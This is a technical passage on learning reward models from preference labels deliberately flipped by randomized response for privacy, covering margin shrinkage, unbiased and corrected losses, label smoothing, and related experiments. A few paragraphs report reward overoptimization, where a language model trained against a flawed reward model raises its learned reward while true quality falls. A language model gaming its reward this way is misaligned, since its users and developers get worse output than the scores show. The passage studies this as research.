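Accuracy measures only how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher, not by how much. Wu therefore also recorded the average margin, which is the reward of the response the annotator preferred minus the reward of the other, averaged over the test pairs. Wu fitted a curve to the results and found that the margin falls to half its clean value at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. At a flip rate of 30%, DeBERTa had therefore lost more than half its margin but only 4.5 points of accuracy.

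Shen and colleagues saw the same compression in the probabilities that their reward models gave to the better response. As they flipped more labels, the probabilities bunched up around 50%, and it became impossible to tell from them which dataset a model had learned from. Calibration error, the average mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell on UltraFeedback from 0.183 with clean labels to 0.086 at a flip rate of 30%. It fell because the models trained on clean labels were overconfident on the benchmark, and the flips happened to lower their confidence. A lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean a better reward model, since a model that answers 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated by this measure.

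Wu cautions that HH-RLHF already contains perhaps 10% to 15% wrong labels, so the deliberate flips add to existing errors. The existing errors affect the quality of the finished model, but they affect the halving point much less. If these errors are random, they shrink a small margin by the same factor with or without the deliberate flips, so the factor cancels when one margin is divided by the other.

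If flips did nothing but scale all rewards down, the correlation between reward and any property of the text would stay the same. In Wu's experiment, the correlation with length went up, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 at a flip rate of 10% and 0.29 at 30%. At 50% it fell back to 0.15, although the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the rewards, reached its peak of 0.39. (The main text of the paper compares 0.16 with 0.39, which mixes the two measures and overstates the rise.)

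Labels flipped half the time carry no information, so if a reward model trained on them prefers long answers, that preference must come from the pretrained network or from the way it was trained. When fewer labels are flipped, the same preference probably influences the model more as the signal from the labels gets weaker. A reward model trained on flipped labels may therefore prefer long answers more than the annotators did.

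### Swapping only clear or only close pairs

Wu also swapped 30% of pairs, choosing them by margin instead of at random. Swapping the pairs with the highest margins left most of the signal intact in both networks, but swapping those with the lowest margins nearly destroyed it. After the low-margin swap, DeBERTa ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels, compared with 23% after the high-margin swap and 20% after random swaps at the same rate.

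The Bradley–Terry model suggests the opposite. If 52% of people prefer the first response, reversing every label turns 52% into 48%, which hardly changes the data, whereas a 95% preference becomes 5%. The high-margin swap should therefore do much more damage. Wu reads the result as a warning that mistakes on ambiguous pairs are especially harmful, but because the result conflicts with this arithmetic, it needs replication before anyone relies on it. Randomized response flips every pair with the same probability, so only the random swaps represent it.

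### Why accuracy hides so much

At a flip rate of 10%, Wu's DeBERTa models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, yet they ranked 11.3% of test pairs in the opposite order from models trained on clean labels. The net loss was small because many of the reversals corrected errors. These figures imply that about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The clean-label models had agreed with the human labels on only 54% of the reversed pairs, which is only slightly better than chance.

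The same calculation gives 61% for the pairs reversed at a flip rate of 30%. As the flip rate rises, the reversals spread from near-ties to pairs where people have a clearer preference. Some of the reversals at 10% may not be caused by flips, because two models trained on the same clean labels with different seeds will also disagree about some close pairs.

Reversing the ranking of a pair lowers expected accuracy more when people agree more about which response is better. If 55% of people prefer the first response, the reversal lowers expected accuracy on that pair from 55% to 45%, but if 95% prefer it, accuracy drops from 95% to 5%. A test set full of close pairs will therefore understate the damage to a reward model. This probably explains part of the contrast between results on HH-RLHF, where an Anthropic researcher and an annotator agree only about 63% of the time, and results on RewardBench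 after training on Skywork.

### Why trained models depart from the formula

With unlimited labels, ignoring the flips shrinks the reward gap for a single pair but never reverses it. Trained models do reverse some pairs, and the simplest explanation is that they have too few labels. Flips weaken the signal but leave the random variation in a sample of labels about as large as before.

Suppose 100 training labels cover one kind of comparison, and 60% of people prefer the first response. With clean labels, the majority favours the wrong response about 2% of the time. At a flip rate of 30%, the expected share of labels favouring the first response falls to 54%, and the majority is wrong about 21% of the time.

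Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, split a neural network reward model's error into a part due to the limited sample and a part due to the network being unable to represent the true reward. A larger network reduces the second part but increases the first. They also prove a tighter limit on the reward lost through wrong choices when most preferences are well away from 50%. In simulations with about 16,000 training comparisons, they moved the preferences for a growing share of pairs to between 40% and 60%, and the trained networks' wrong choices lost more reward. Flips also move preferences towards 50%, so they should do the same kind of harm.

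Memorization is another possible cause. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) states that reward models trained on noisy labels tend to memorize erroneous patterns. A model that had memorized its flipped labels would have a low loss on them. Zhang, Jing and colleagues measured each pair's loss after ordinary training with 40% of labels flipped. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 78% were flipped, so the model had mostly not memorized the false labels. Memorization should also produce large gaps in the wrong direction, but Wu found no increase in confident errors. However, Wu trained for only one pass, and several passes would give a network more opportunity to memorize.

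The margins are harder to explain. Setting the learned gap to half the true gap z in the shrinkage formula gives the flip rate at which the gap should halve:

q = 1 / (4 cosh²(z/4)),

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The result is 25% for very small gaps, 20% for a gap of 2 and 15% for a gap of 3. DeBERTa's 16.3% corresponds to a gap of about 2.7. That is possible if the gaps in HH-RLHF are very unequal. For example, if 40% of test pairs had a gap of 2.7 and the rest were exact ties, a perfect reward model would be right on about 68% of pairs, close to DeBERTa's accuracy with clean labels.

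But the formula can't account for both networks, because Gemma learned from the same data and its halving point of 32.6% is later than the formula allows for a gap of any size. Wu suggests that larger networks withstand flips better, but the two networks also differ in architecture and learning rate. Wu tested no flip rate between 30% and 50%, so Gemma's halving point comes from a curve drawn across that interval. A single pass through 160,800 pairs may also stop well short of the end point that the formula describes, and how far short may differ between the networks.

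### Training a language model on the shrunken gaps

In the formula that Rafailov and colleagues use, β sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If every reward gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 2q, the effect is the same as raising β to β/(1 − 2q), so the language model stays closer to the reference model and gains less reward. Many developers would correct for this without knowing it, because they try several values of β and keep the one that gives the best responses.

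No choice of β makes up for the ceiling on large gaps. For example, the reward for response A might be 1 higher than for response B and 6 higher than for response C to the same prompt. If annotators compare A with B and A with C, with unlimited labels and a flip rate of 0.1, the learned gaps are 0.78 and 2.18, respectively.

| Response | Reference model | Clean labels, β = 1 | Flipped labels, β = 1 | Flipped labels, β = 0.36 |
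|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 73.1% | 67.3% | 89.4% |
| B | 45% | 26.9% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| C | 10% | 0.04% | 1.7% | 0.05% |

With β unchanged, the balance between A and B is nearly right, but the language model gives the bad response C about 42 times as often as it should. Lowering β to 0.36 makes C rare again but cuts B to well under half its proper share. If C were a dangerous answer, the developer would have to choose between a model that gives it too often and one that loses much of the variety among good answers.

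The same arithmetic applies to DPO. Zhang, Jing and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers of DPO-trained models with reference answers, and counted ties as half a win. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the score from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness prompts and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness prompts.

Shrinking the true rewards by a constant factor cannot cause overoptimization, because anything that raised the learned reward would also raise the true one. So when a language model trained on flipped labels gets worse as its learned reward rises, the reward model must have some of the relative rewards wrong.

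Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, observed overoptimization with 25% of labels flipped. They labelled the training pairs with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained a language model against the smaller models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this. With a single small reward model, overoptimization stopped only when they raised the KL penalty to 0.2, which significantly lowered the true reward. In a similar experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), 15% label noise lowered the true reward under every training algorithm tested.

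### Picking the best of several responses

Best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring of N responses, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Uniform shrinkage or a ceiling on the scores does not change which response it picks, as long as the order stays the same.

Wu tested this on 200 prompts from HH-RLHF, with 64 responses to each from the language model Gemma-3n-E4B. Reward models trained at each flip rate picked the best of up to 64 responses, and the reward model trained on clean labels scored their choices. Picking with the clean-label model itself raised the score by 0.335 over picking at random. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and was practically zero at 50%.

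The clean-label model scores the responses, so the test measures how closely they match what a model learns from clean labels, not their quality. Smaller margins alone can't change which response scores highest, so the loss in score must come from changes in the order of the candidates. Wu instead presents the result as confirmation that the loss of margin harms the final output.

Wu also points out that every reward model, even the one trained with 50% of labels flipped, gave higher scores as N grew. This would happen with any scoring rule, including a random one, because the maximum of a larger set is higher on average. A developer who watches only these scores will therefore see what looks like steady progress, however many labels are false.

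In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to produce a larger set of labels, covering up to 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. When the labels always favoured the response with the higher reward, the best achievable gain in true reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They repeated the experiment for the two smaller model sizes with random labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. The trend was the same, but the curve fit slightly less well. For best-of-N with the smallest model, the share of variation that the curve explained fell from 99.2% to 95.1%.

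Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed a third of the labels overall, often on close pairs and rarely on lopsided ones. Clean labels follow the same pattern when people disagree, and the ordinary log loss handles it without bias. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn from labels with much random disagreement. Randomized response flips labels at a fixed rate, so at the same average rate it would reverse a third of the labels even on lopsided pairs, and those reversals create the ceiling.

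Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds and combined their scores. Compared with a single reward model, this improved the final best-of-N result by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with 25% of labels flipped. Combining models helps when their errors differ, so some of the damage from flips seems to be random error that varies from one training run to the next. Combining models can't restore the size of the gaps, because all five learn from the same biased log-odds.

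## The unbiased loss

A developer who knows q can correct for the biased log-odds by changing the loss. The *unbiased loss* scores each flipped label twice, once as recorded and once reversed, and combines the two scores so that the effect of the flips cancels on average:

[(1 − q)·loss(recorded label) − q·loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2q).

The formula comes from solving for two weights, a for the recorded label and b for the reversed one. Let A be the ordinary loss on the clean label and B the loss on its opposite. With probability 1 − q the dataset records the clean label, and the weighted loss is aA + bB. With probability q it records the opposite, and the weighted loss is aB + bA. For the average to equal A whatever A and B are, the weights must satisfy

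a(1 − q) + bq = 1 and aq + b(1 − q) = 0,

which gives a = (1 − q)/(1 − 2q) and b = −q/(1 − 2q). Averaging over the flip confirms it:

(1 − q)·[(1 − q)A − qB]/(1 − 2q) + q·[(1 − q)B − qA]/(1 − 2q)
= [(1 − q)² − q²]·A/(1 − 2q) = A. ∎

The last step works because (1 − q)² − q² equals 1 − 2q. The proof doesn't depend on which loss the developer uses or how the model computes its rewards.

At q = 0.25 the weights are 1.5 and −0.5. Warner's survey formula gives the same two numbers for a single answer. It subtracts q from the share of "yes" answers and divides the result by 1 − 2q, so one "yes" counts as 1.5 and one "no" as −0.5. Neither number is a possible proportion, but the average over many answers is right.

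Suppose a person chose the first response, and the model gives it a reward 1 higher than the second. The loss is 0.313 on the clean label and 1.313 on its opposite. The dataset records the real choice three times in four, and the unbiased loss is then 1.5 × 0.313 − 0.5 × 1.313 = −0.187. It records the opposite one time in four, and the unbiased loss is then 1.5 × 1.313 − 0.5 × 0.313 = 1.813. The weighted average of the two is 0.313, which equals the loss on the clean label.

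### From noisy classification to reward models

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved the general result for two-class classifiers. They allowed each class a different flip rate and assumed that both rates were known. On one synthetic dataset, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. They credit Stempfel and Ralaivola (2009) with an earlier version that covered only the hinge loss, which is used in support vector machines. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) derives the same formula by inverting a matrix of the flip probabilities.

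One flip rate is enough to describe the noise in preference labels, even when the flips are not deliberate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that two unequal rates reduce to one, because swapping the two responses turns one kind of error into the other. Randomized response flips both labels at the same rate by design.

Nagarajan Natarajan also co-wrote both papers that brought the loss to preference data. In the 2023 paper on private reward estimation, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan reached it by way of the log-odds. They looked for a score for each flipped label such that the log of the ratio between the two labels' scores equals the clean log-odds, and chose

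σ(h)^(1 − q) / (1 − σ(h))^q,

where h is the model's reward gap in favour of the recorded label. Taking minus the logarithm gives the top line of the unbiased loss. But matching the log-odds can't be what makes the correction work, because the uncorrected score σ(h) has the same property. The averaging proof is the real justification.

In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues bounded a classifier's errors on clean data. The two preference papers instead bound the error in the reward parameters, which is closer to recovering the gaps. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied the formula to the DPO loss in 2024 and called the result robust DPO, or rDPO. They also give a version for a separate reward model, with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss in both terms.

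Some versions of the loss leave out the division by 1 − 2q. The same model still has the lowest loss, but each training step is smaller. At q = 0.45, the steps are a tenth as large, so a learning rate that works for one version may fail for the other.

### A constant push towards the recorded label

For the log loss, the correction has a simple form. Reversing the label changes the sign of h, and −log σ(−h) is exactly h larger than −log σ(h). Substituting this into the unbiased loss gives

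unbiased loss = −log σ(h) − [q/(1 − 2q)]·h.

So the correction only subtracts a multiple of the gap from the loss. During training, the ordinary loss pushes the gap towards the recorded choice with strength 1 − σ(h), which shrinks as the model scores that choice further above the other. The correction adds a constant push of q/(1 − 2q), which is 0.125 at q = 0.1, 0.5 at q = 0.25 and 2 at q = 0.4. In terms of the privacy budget ε, this constant is 1/(e^ε − 1).

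The unbiased loss pushes the model harder toward every recorded label, so, as Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan acknowledge, it moves the model more aggressively in the wrong direction when the label is flipped. But the recorded label matches the person's choice with probability 1 − q, so the extra push is in the right direction more often than not. Its average strength in the direction of the real choice is (1 − 2q) × q/(1 − 2q), which is q. Without the correction, the average push is weaker than it would be with unflipped labels by exactly q, so the extra push makes up the difference.

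In the earlier example of a lopsided pair, with a true gap of 6 and q = 0.1, uncorrected training reduced the gap to 2.18. With the correction, each label for the better response raises the gap by 0.127 units and each contrary label lowers it by 1.123. After flipping, 89.8% of labels favor the better response and 10.2% favor the other, so the average increase and decrease are both 0.114 and the gap stays at 6.

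### What unlimited labels give back

Let p' be the share of flipped labels that favour the first response of a pair. With unlimited labels, the unbiased loss is lowest at the gap h that satisfies

σ(h) = (p' − q)/(1 − 2q).

This is Warner's formula again. Because p' = q + (1 − 2q)σ(z), the right-hand side equals σ(z), so h equals the true gap z and the learned gaps no longer have a ceiling.

The recovered gaps also add up across pairs. In the earlier example with four responses and three comparisons, uncorrected training ranked B above A. The unbiased loss recovers the true rewards, with A first, as it does for any set of comparisons that would have determined the rewards on clean labels.

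The unbiased loss has the same average as the clean loss at every setting of the network's parameters. With unlimited labels the two losses are the same function, so the same ranking and reward gaps minimize both. For neural networks, this result is much stronger than the theorem about equal comparisons, which requires every response to have its own reward. It also holds when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, the flipped labels lead to the same compromise as the clean ones, including any misordering.

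A real dataset has a limited number of labels, each randomly flipped or kept just once, so the unbiased loss on that dataset is only an estimate of the clean loss. The estimate becomes less precise as q rises, especially for lopsided pairs.

### Convex, but with no floor

The unbiased log loss is convex in the reward gap h, so its curve bends upwards everywhere and has no false minima. It equals the ordinary log loss minus a multiple of h, which doesn't affect the curvature, so both losses have curvature σ(h)(1 − σ(h)). If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the unbiased loss is also convex in the weights. Neither loss is convex in the parameters of a neural network.

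Natarajan and colleagues show that if a convex loss has the same curvature for a label and its reverse, the corrected loss is also convex. The log loss and the squared loss meet this condition, but the hinge loss doesn't. At q = 0.25, the slope of the corrected hinge loss falls from −1.5 to −2 as h rises, then increases to −0.5, whereas the slope of a convex function never falls. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan suggest applying their correction to SLiC, an alternative to DPO that uses a hinge loss. The corrected loss would be unbiased but not convex.

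The ordinary log loss can't go below zero, but the tilt that removes the bias also removes this lower bound. On a single example at q = 0.25, the unbiased loss is about −5 at a gap of 10 and −50 at a gap of 100, and it goes to minus infinity as the gap grows. Opposing labels on the same or similar pairs normally stop the gap from growing. If a pair's gap is fitted independently of other pairs, the loss has a finite minimum only when the share of recorded labels favouring the first response lies between q and 1 − q. For example, if eight of ten labels favour the first response at q = 0.25, Warner's formula estimates the clean share at 110%, which no gap can produce.

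With one label per pair, the recorded share is always 0% or 100%, so a network that can memorize the labels can keep lowering its training loss indefinitely. Its ranking of the training pairs would then reproduce the flipped labels.

The ordinary loss also rewards memorization, but less and less as the gap grows. If we train repeatedly on one isolated label with steps of size 1, the gap after 1,000 steps is about 7 under the ordinary loss and about 500 under the unbiased loss at q = 0.25.

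### Evidence on overfitting

*Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (Chou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) studied this failure in image classifiers, using *complementary labels*, each of which names one class that an image does not belong to. These labels also have an unbiased loss that gives some terms a negative weight.

They trained three groups of networks for 300 passes through the data. The first group learned from ordinary labels. The second used the unbiased loss with one complementary label per image, drawn once and kept. The third used the same loss but drew a new complementary label for each image on every pass. With fixed labels, the training loss became strongly negative, and it fell further in more flexible networks. When the labels were redrawn, the loss fluctuated but did not stay negative. Since both groups minimized the same loss, the persistent negative values came from reusing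 a single random draw.

Redrawing the flips on every pass would therefore help a reward model too, but each new flip would add to the privacy budget.

Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to how validation and training use labels. Validation tests a fixed model on fresh labels, so the errors in an unbiased estimate average out. Training adjusts the model to fit a fixed set of labels, so the model can exploit the errors. They found that the training steps computed from the unbiased loss were right on average but varied so much that they were usually far from the steps ordinary labels would have given.

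The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for preference labels. With ten classes, the unbiased loss gives the named class a weight of −8, compared with −0.5 for a reversed preference label at q = 0.25. The weight for preferences reaches −8 only at a flip rate of 0.47. Three hundred passes also give the model a lot of opportunity to memorize. Still, Chou and colleagues point out that the root cause, having one fixed label per example, is also present when learning from ordinary noisy labels. They cite work by Patrini and colleagues on noisy image labels, where correcting the predicted probabilities did better than the unbiased loss.

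There is less direct evidence on reward models. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the unbiased loss among its baselines. (The "unbiased" in the title refers to the paper's own method, a form of corrected likelihood.) Averaged over two datasets and three flip rates, the unbiased loss improved on the ordinary loss by only 0.2 points of win rate with one language model and 2.0 with another. Overfitting could explain such small gains, but win rates alone aren't enough to show that it did.

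### Keeping the loss under control

The simplest precaution is to use each label only once. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan analyse a training algorithm that makes a single pass through the data. When the algorithm reaches a label, the model's parameters do not yet depend on whether that label was flipped, so the next step, averaged over the random flip, points in exactly the same direction as the step the clean label would have produced. On a second pass the parameters already depend on the flip, so the argument no longer holds.

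Their algorithm also keeps the reward parameters within a fixed bound by pulling them back after every step. If no reward gap can exceed 5, the loss on one example at q = 0.25 can't fall below about −2.5. The mathematical guarantees in both preference papers rely on bounds of this kind. A bound doesn't prevent memorization, because a network that fits every label would push every gap to the limit. If the developer sets the limit below the largest true gap, it also becomes a new ceiling on the gaps the model can learn.

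A penalty on large gaps has a similar drawback. If the developer adds 0.05h² to the loss for each label at q = 0.25, the gap learned from an isolated label stops at about 5.1 instead of growing forever. But on a pair with unlimited labels and a true gap of 2, the penalty reduces the learned gap to 1.17. Uncorrected training would have given 0.80, so the penalty undoes about two thirds of the correction. A weaker penalty shrinks real gaps less but lets the gaps learned from isolated labels grow larger.

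Early stopping ends training before the network has time to memorize. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2026) analyse DPO and related methods after a limited number of steps, on the grounds that real training rarely runs to convergence. They describe how performance on new data declines as the noise rate rises, but only for the usual losses, without this correction.

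A developer can decide when to stop training without any clean labels. The unbiased loss is reliable for checking a model on flipped labels held out of training, because the model could not adapt to those flips. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* shows that when the loss counts errors, the correction subtracts q from the error rate on flipped labels and divides the result by 1 − 2q. The same rule corrects accuracy, so a reward model that agrees with 62% of held-out flipped labels at q = 0.25 should agree with about 74% of clean ones.

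An average training loss well below zero on a large dataset also means the model has fitted the flips. Negative values on single labels are normal, as in the worked example, but the average estimates the clean loss, which can't be negative. The ordinary log loss shows the problem earlier. *Label Noise* (2023) observes that randomness in the labels sets a minimum loss that even a perfect model can't beat. At q = 0.25, this minimum is 0.562 even if one response in each pair is always preferred, because a random quarter of the labels are still flipped. A reward model whose ordinary loss on its flipped training labels is clearly below the minimum has memorized some of them.

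Chou and colleagues also describe two safeguards from Ishida and colleagues. One stops parts of the training loss from going negative, and the other reverses the training step when they do. Both improved results with complementary labels, though Chou and colleagues object that the safeguards treat the symptom and lack a theoretical basis.

### Label smoothing in effect flips the labels again

*Label smoothing* looks very similar to the unbiased loss, but it has the opposite effect on the gaps. Its formula has a plus sign and no denominator:

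(1 − q)·loss(recorded label) + q·loss(reversed label).

Eric Mitchell proposed this loss for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, and other researchers have used it to train reward models. A reward model pools many labels, and the flips have already moved the share of votes for each response towards 50%. Smoothing then reduces the remaining distance from 50% by the same proportion. The reasoning for smoothing is plausible only for one label at a time. If a recorded vote has a 25% chance of being false, the model should not be more than 75% sure of it.

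Suppose 90% of people prefer the first response. Flipping each label with probability q = 0.25 leaves 70% of the labels in its favour, and smoothing changes the model's target to 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%, or 60%. With unlimited labels, smoothing is therefore equivalent to uncorrected training at a flip rate of 2q(1 − q), which is 37.5% here.

Each loss can be described by the target it sets for the predicted probability that the first response wins.

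| Loss used on labels flipped at q = 0.25 | Target when the label favours the first response | Target when it favours the second | Fitted preference (clean: 90%) | Learned gap (true: 2.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 1 | 0 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Label smoothing | 0.75 | 0.25 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Unbiased loss | 1.5 | −0.5 | 90% | 2.20 |

The training steps show the same contrast. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan prove that smoothing subtracts q from every label's gradient weight, while the unbiased loss adds q/(1 − 2q). Smoothing therefore can't repair a ranking that the flips have reversed. In the four-response example with three comparisons and q = 0.1, smoothing leaves B ahead of A by 2.63 to 1.51.

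Smoothing protects against memorization. At q = 0.25, a single label can't widen a gap beyond 1.10, because the model reaches its 75% target at that point. A developer with few labels and a very flexible network might accept smaller gaps in exchange for this stability. But smoothing doesn't undo the flips, even though its formula closely resembles one that does.

Some published formulas for the unbiased loss are wrong. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) defines robust DPO with the label-smoothing loss instead of the unbiased one. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, adapt the unbiased loss to a version of DPO that scores separate segments of each response. Their printed formula has the minus sign and the denominator but doesn't reverse the label in the second term, so the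 two terms combine into the ordinary, uncorrected loss. Anyone implementing the unbiased loss can test for both errors by averaging it over the flipped and unflipped versions of one label, weighted by their probabilities, and checking that the result equals the clean loss.

### Choosing among more than two responses

Annotators sometimes pick the best of K responses instead of the better of two, and randomized response extends to this case. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan use a version that reports the real choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and each of the other responses with probability 1/(e^ε + K − 1). They assume that people choose according to the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry in which the probability of picking a response is proportional to e^reward.

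They state the correction as a formula for the training step, which corresponds to the loss

[(e^ε + K − 1)·loss(recorded choice) − sum of the losses for all K choices] / (e^ε − 1).

For K = 2, this is the unbiased loss from before. With K = 4 and ε = 1.1, the budget that gives q = 0.25 for two responses, the procedure reports the real choice half the time and each of the other three responses one time in six. The loss gives the recorded choice a weight of 2.5 and each of the others a weight of −0.5. Averaged over the possible reports, the real choice has a weight of 1 and each of the other three has a weight of 0.

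For every response other than the recorded choice, the correction still pushes up the recorded choice's lead over that response with constant strength 1/(e^ε − 1), the same as for two responses. As before, the loss is convex in the rewards and unbounded below. With more responses, the correction can tolerate a higher rate of wrong labels. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information when there are two responses, but with four, the real choice is still three times as likely to be recorded as any other single response, so the correction can recover the clean preferences.

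Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan cover full rankings, in which the annotator orders all K responses. Their noise model keeps the true ranking with probability 1 − q and otherwise replaces it with one of the remaining rankings, each equally likely. If N is the number of possible rankings, the unbiased loss is

[(N − 1 − q)·loss(recorded ranking) − q·(sum of the losses for all other rankings)] / [(1 − q)N − 1].

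There are 24 ways to rank four responses, so each label requires computing 24 losses. For ten responses there are more than 3.6 million, which makes adding up the losses one by one impractical. Having more possible rankings also makes the labels noisier at the same privacy level. At ε = 1.1, randomized response over 24 rankings would report the true one only about 12% of the time.

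## Corrected likelihood and losses that keep only the order

The unbiased loss reweights the labels and leaves the model's prediction alone. The *corrected likelihood* keeps the ordinary log loss and changes the prediction instead. If h is the model's reward gap in favour of the recorded label, a clean label would agree with the record with probability σ(h), and a flipped label with probability q + (1 − 2q)σ(h). The loss is minus the logarithm of the second probability:

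−log(q + (1 − 2q)σ(h)).

With unlimited labels for one pair, this loss is lowest where the predicted share of labels favoring one response after flipping equals the observed share, q + (1 − 2q)σ(z). That happens at h = z, so the corrected likelihood recovers the true gap, as the unbiased loss does. It also ranks A first in the four-response example, because the clean labels there follow the Bradley–Terry model.

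### Bounded, but not convex

The predicted probability always lies between q and 1 − q, so the loss lies between −log(1 − q) and −log q, or between 0.29 and 1.39 at q = 0.25. A single label therefore can't produce a very large loss, and memorizing labels can't make the loss negative.

During training, each label pushes the gap towards the recorded choice with strength

(1 − 2q)σ(h)(1 − σ(h)) / (q + (1 − 2q)σ(h)).

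This equals w − σ(h), where w is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the recorded label is the one the person gave. When the model's rewards strongly contradict a label, a flip becomes the more likely explanation, so w and the push both fall towards zero. If a label contradicts a gap of 6 and q = 0.25, the ordinary loss pushes with strength 1.00, the unbiased loss with 1.50 and the corrected likelihood with 0.005.

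Because the gradient is so weak, if the model starts out badly wrong about a pair, correct labels move it about 200 times more slowly than under the ordinary loss. Starting with the rewards close together avoids most of this slowdown.

The corrected loss pushes h up most strongly at h = −ε/2 and more weakly on either side, whereas a convex loss never pushes harder as h rises. This is harmless for a single pair, because the average loss still has only one minimum. But when comparisons share parameters, a small sample can create a false minimum. Suppose the reward is θ times some feature of the text. One label favours a response whose feature is 10 higher, and ten labels each favour a response whose feature is 0.5 lower. At q = 0.25, training that starts from θ = 0 stops near θ = 0.13 with a total loss of 7.54, although a large negative θ gives a total of about 4.26.

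A model trained with the corrected likelihood can still memorize labels, but slowly. After 1,000 steps on one isolated label at q = 0.25, the gap is about 6.5, compared with 7 under the ordinary loss and 500 under the unbiased loss.

### From surveys to simulated robots

Survey statisticians worked out this loss decades before anyone trained a reward model. They used it to study how a sensitive behaviour depends on characteristics such as age or income when a device like Warner's spinner randomizes the answers. According to *The logistic regression model with response variables subject to randomized response* (van den Hout, van der Heijden and Gilchrist, 2007), Maddala first wrote down the likelihood in 1983, and Scheers and Dayton discussed it in 1988 for Warner's design and one other. Van den Hout and colleagues write the probability of a "yes" as c + d·σ(βx), where x holds the person's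 characteristics and β the coefficients. Warner's design has c = q and d = 1 − 2q, which gives exactly the corrected likelihood.

They applied the method to a 2004 Dutch survey of 753 people about unemployment benefit. In their estimates, being ten years older raised the odds of unreported voluntary work by about half and lowered the odds of having made too few job applications by a little under a third. They also showed that standard regression software can fit the model once the user redefines one function. In *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015) developed further regression methods and released them as free software. They also remarked that they had found surprisingly few applications of the technique.

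*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), one of the founding papers of RLHF, uses the same formula. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. When fitting the reward model, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. A random answer is wrong half the time, so the predicted probability becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(h), which is the corrected likelihood at q = 0.05. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better. Under the ordinary loss, a 5% error rate would cap the gap for any single pair at 2.94.

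Christiano and colleagues (2017) did not deliberately flip labels, so their q was an assumption about human error. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that Christiano and colleagues did not explain why they chose 10%, and they learn the constant from data. With randomized response, the developer already knows this constant.

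### A guarantee that stops at ε = 2LB

Chowdhury and colleagues considered the corrected likelihood in their 2023 paper on private reward estimation but chose the unbiased loss instead. Their reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, where each feature vector has norm at most L and the weight vector has norm at most B. They bound the error in the weights only when ε exceeds 2LB, and the bound grows without limit as ε approaches 2LB.

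The condition is needed because the proof requires the loss to curve upwards for every possible label and every allowed setting of the weights. The curvature is positive only where h is above −ε/2, so ε has to exceed twice the largest possible gap. Two feature vectors of length L can differ by 2L, which makes the largest gap 2LB and the strict condition ε > 4LB. The appendix leaves this constant unspecified. The restriction is severe, because at ε = 1 the proof covers only gaps below 0.5, meaning that no preference may be stronger than 62%. To allow a gap of 3, the developer would have to keep q below about 0.0025, or one flip in 400 labels.

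None of this shows that the estimator fails at smaller ε. With unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, it has no false minimum at any flip rate below one half. To see why, start from any wrong weights and move in a straight line towards the true ones. Because the reward is a weighted sum, every gap moves steadily towards its true value. The average loss for each pair falls as its gap approaches the true value, so the total falls all the way. ∎

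This argument doesn't give an error bound for a limited number of labels, which the convexity was used to obtain. The objection matters less for a neural network, since neither loss is convex in the network's parameters.

The corrected likelihood has to predict smaller log-odds than the clean ones, because its predictions must match the labels and flipping shrinks the labels' log-odds by the same amount. Chowdhury and colleagues also treat this as a defect that makes the corrected likelihood ill-suited to the task.

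A better reason to prefer the unbiased loss is that it still matches training on clean labels when people's choices depart from the Bradley–Terry model, while the corrected likelihood is not guaranteed to. Suppose 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c and 82% prefer b to c, and annotators compare all three pairs equally often. Ordinary training on clean labels puts b first, 0.03 ahead of a. The unbiased loss on flipped labels gives the same result, and even uncorrected training keeps b first. The corrected likelihood at q = 0.25 puts a ahead by 0.02, though these margins are tiny. The order can change because the corrected likelihood is fitted to the flipped labels, and when no fit is perfect, the best fit to those labels can differ from the best fit to the clean ones.

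### Losses that need no flip rate

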